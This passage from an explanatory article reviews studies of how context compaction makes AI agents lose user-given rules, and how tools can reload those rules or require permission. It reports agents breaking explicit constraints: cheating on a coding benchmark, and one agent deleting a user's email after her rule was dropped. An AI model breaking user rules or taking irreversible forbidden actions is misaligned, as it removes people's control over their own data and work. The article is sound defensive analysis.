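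They then looked at 44 real coding sessions and found 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction and that still applied. The next summary left out 19% of these. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, such as "add a search box", but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as "pause for my review between steps", and 36.8% of the exclusions, such as "don't touch the payment code". With a second judge model, the measured overall loss was 24.5%, and the broad pattern was the same.

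This makes sense if the model writing a summary focuses on what the next step needs. A missing feature leaves the plan obviously incomplete, but the agent can continue without the exclusion.

### Cheating before and after the first compaction

Salle and colleagues say in their main text that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so it couldn't have started because a summary had lost the rules. Their appendix shows that cheating began this early for only one of the models. The table gives the timing of the first violation in each run where an agent broke a rule.

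| When the agent first broke a rule | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any compaction | 10 runs | 1 run | 0 runs |
| After compaction, with the rule in the latest summary | 0 runs | 0 runs | 3 runs |
| After compaction, with the rule missing | 1 run | 9 runs | 6 runs |
| Unclear | 1 run | 1 run | 1 run |

Claude usually broke a rule within about the first 30 steps of a run of around 1,400, while the rules were still in its context, so compaction can't have caused those violations. The GPT models mostly broke a rule after a summary had dropped it, but this doesn't show that the loss caused the violation. Their summaries dropped most rules nearly every time, so almost any violation after a compaction would involve a dropped rule.

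To get around this, the researchers compared rules that a summary had kept with rules that it had dropped, and counted violations before the next compaction. Agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) when the summary had dropped it and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) when the summary had kept it. In the real coding sessions, they broke 7 of 24 dropped constraints (29%) and 26 of 137 kept ones (19%). Both comparisons suggest that dropping a rule does some harm, but neither difference is statistically significant.

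These weak results are compatible with Chen's strong ones, because Chen's sessions all ended with a request that the rule forbade. In the coding sessions, half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again, and an agent that has lost the ban on internet access may have no need to go online. Losing a rule is dangerous when something later in the session gives the agent a reason to break it, such as a large inbox full of old newsletters.

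### Why the survival rates differ

The share of rules that survive compaction ranges from almost none to nearly nine in ten across these experiments.

| Test | What had to survive | Who or what wrote the summary | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | One rule in the first message | gpt-oss-120b | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues, long histories | One rule in the first message | Eight methods | 17% on average |
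| Wang and colleagues, software reports | A rule from the original report | Six methods | 1% to 29% |
| Chen | One rule given early | Several models, 15 to 300 words | 23% to 88% |
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | Three rules in the first message | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | 9%, 41%, 83% |
| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | Rules given at any point | Claude Code | 81% |

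How many rules are lost depends a lot on which model writes the summary. On ProgramBench, all three models had the same rules and the same summary prompt, but one kept nine times as many rules as another. Most of Wang's tests also used open models that are weaker than the ones people normally use for long coding jobs.

The loss of rules also depends on how much the summary leaves out. In Wang's tests, a 100,000-token history was on average 182 times as long as the summary that replaced it. Chen's results with different word limits suggest that even a modestly longer summary would keep many rules that would otherwise be lost.

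The judges also applied different standards. For the real coding sessions, a constraint counted as preserved if the summary clearly implied it, so a summary that described a half-built search box preserved the request for one even without mentioning the request. For ProgramBench, the summary had to state the rule explicitly. Wang's judge accepted a paraphrase but not a vague similarity. Part of the gap between 81% and 17% comes from these different standards.

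Finally, the rules differ. People in real sessions mostly gave constraints on what they were building, and the researchers counted only those that still applied when the summary was written. Wang's 15 rules were often unrelated to the history around them, so a model could reasonably assume they no longer applied. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rules from real software reports were also poorly preserved.

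These percentages are of little use for predicting how a particular tool will behave. A user would learn more by giving the agent a harmless rule at the start of a session, triggering a compaction by hand if the tool allows it, and then asking which rules still apply.

### What the tools reload

Some tools reload certain instructions after each compaction so that they don't depend on the summary. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code automatically reloads most of what it loads at startup and rereads up to five files. claudefa.st's *what survives compaction*, an unofficial guide, reports that the main CLAUDE.md file reloads immediately, that a rule that applies only to certain files reloads when the agent next reads one of them, and that anything the user typed in the chat survives only if the summary includes it.

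OpenClaw can do something similar. A change to its code, *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*, added a setting for which sections of AGENTS.md to put back after compaction. OpenClaw also has a file called MEMORY.md, whose contents survive compaction. After the deletions, Yue's agent told her it would add her request as a permanent rule, and according to Tom's Hardware it edited MEMORY.md.

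Where a user states a rule can matter more than how firmly she words it. Yue typed her rule into the chat. If she had put it in a file that the software reloads, the model would have seen it again after every compaction. A system prompt also works, if the user can edit it. Chen found that compaction did not increase violations of company rules in the system prompt, but it increased violations by 50 points for rules in a user message and by 45 points for rules in a memory entry.

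Reloading a rule was enough to make agents follow it in Chen's tests, although the experiments with context files showed that agents don't always follow a rule they can see. Chen set the software to store the exact words of each rule separately and add them back after every compaction. The added text took up about 47 tokens. Violations fell to zero for all seven models and stayed there when the rule was one of 16. The agents didn't become too cautious either. They completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history.

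This requires deciding which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrived and add any standing rule to a list. The software attached the list to every summary. Between 90% and 95% of rules then survived, and the downstream model chose the compliant option 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%.

In the same test, gpt-oss complied much more often when the history was compacted and the rule attached than when the history was left whole. With the full 100,000-token history and the rule in its first message, it chose the compliant option 59% to 71% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% with no rule. With a short summary followed by the rule, it did so at least 93% of the time.

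The list has weaknesses that the survival rate doesn't measure. The small model adds new rules but has no step for removing old ones, so "don't delete anything until I say so" would stay on the list after the user had given permission. The model also leaves out doubtful cases and instructions that seem to apply only to the current task. It might well have left out Yue's instruction, which was attached to one request about one inbox, but the inbox experiment didn't include this method.

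A summary can also affect an agent in other ways, even when the rule is kept. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that operated simulated apps, using a version of OpenClaw's compaction. At the point where the agent should have finished, they changed only how it saw the history and kept the task and fixed instructions the same. With the full history, the agent finished in the required form 61% of the time. With a summary and a 2,000-token context limit, it did so 37% of the time, and more often it kept working. Keeping only the most recent messages gave 68%, so this method helped the agent keep track of its progress even though it was the worst at preserving early rules. A tool could combine the two approaches by keeping recent messages and adding the rules back word for word.

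It is better not to rely on text instructions for an action as hard to reverse as deleting email. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, separates instructions in a project file, which are advisory, from permission rules, which the software enforces. In the inbox experiment, the delete tool ran whenever the agent called it. If the tool had required the user's approval for every call, the agent couldn't have deleted anything without her approval in the 30 sessions, whether or not the summary included the rule, or in the 13 sessions where she had just repeated it.
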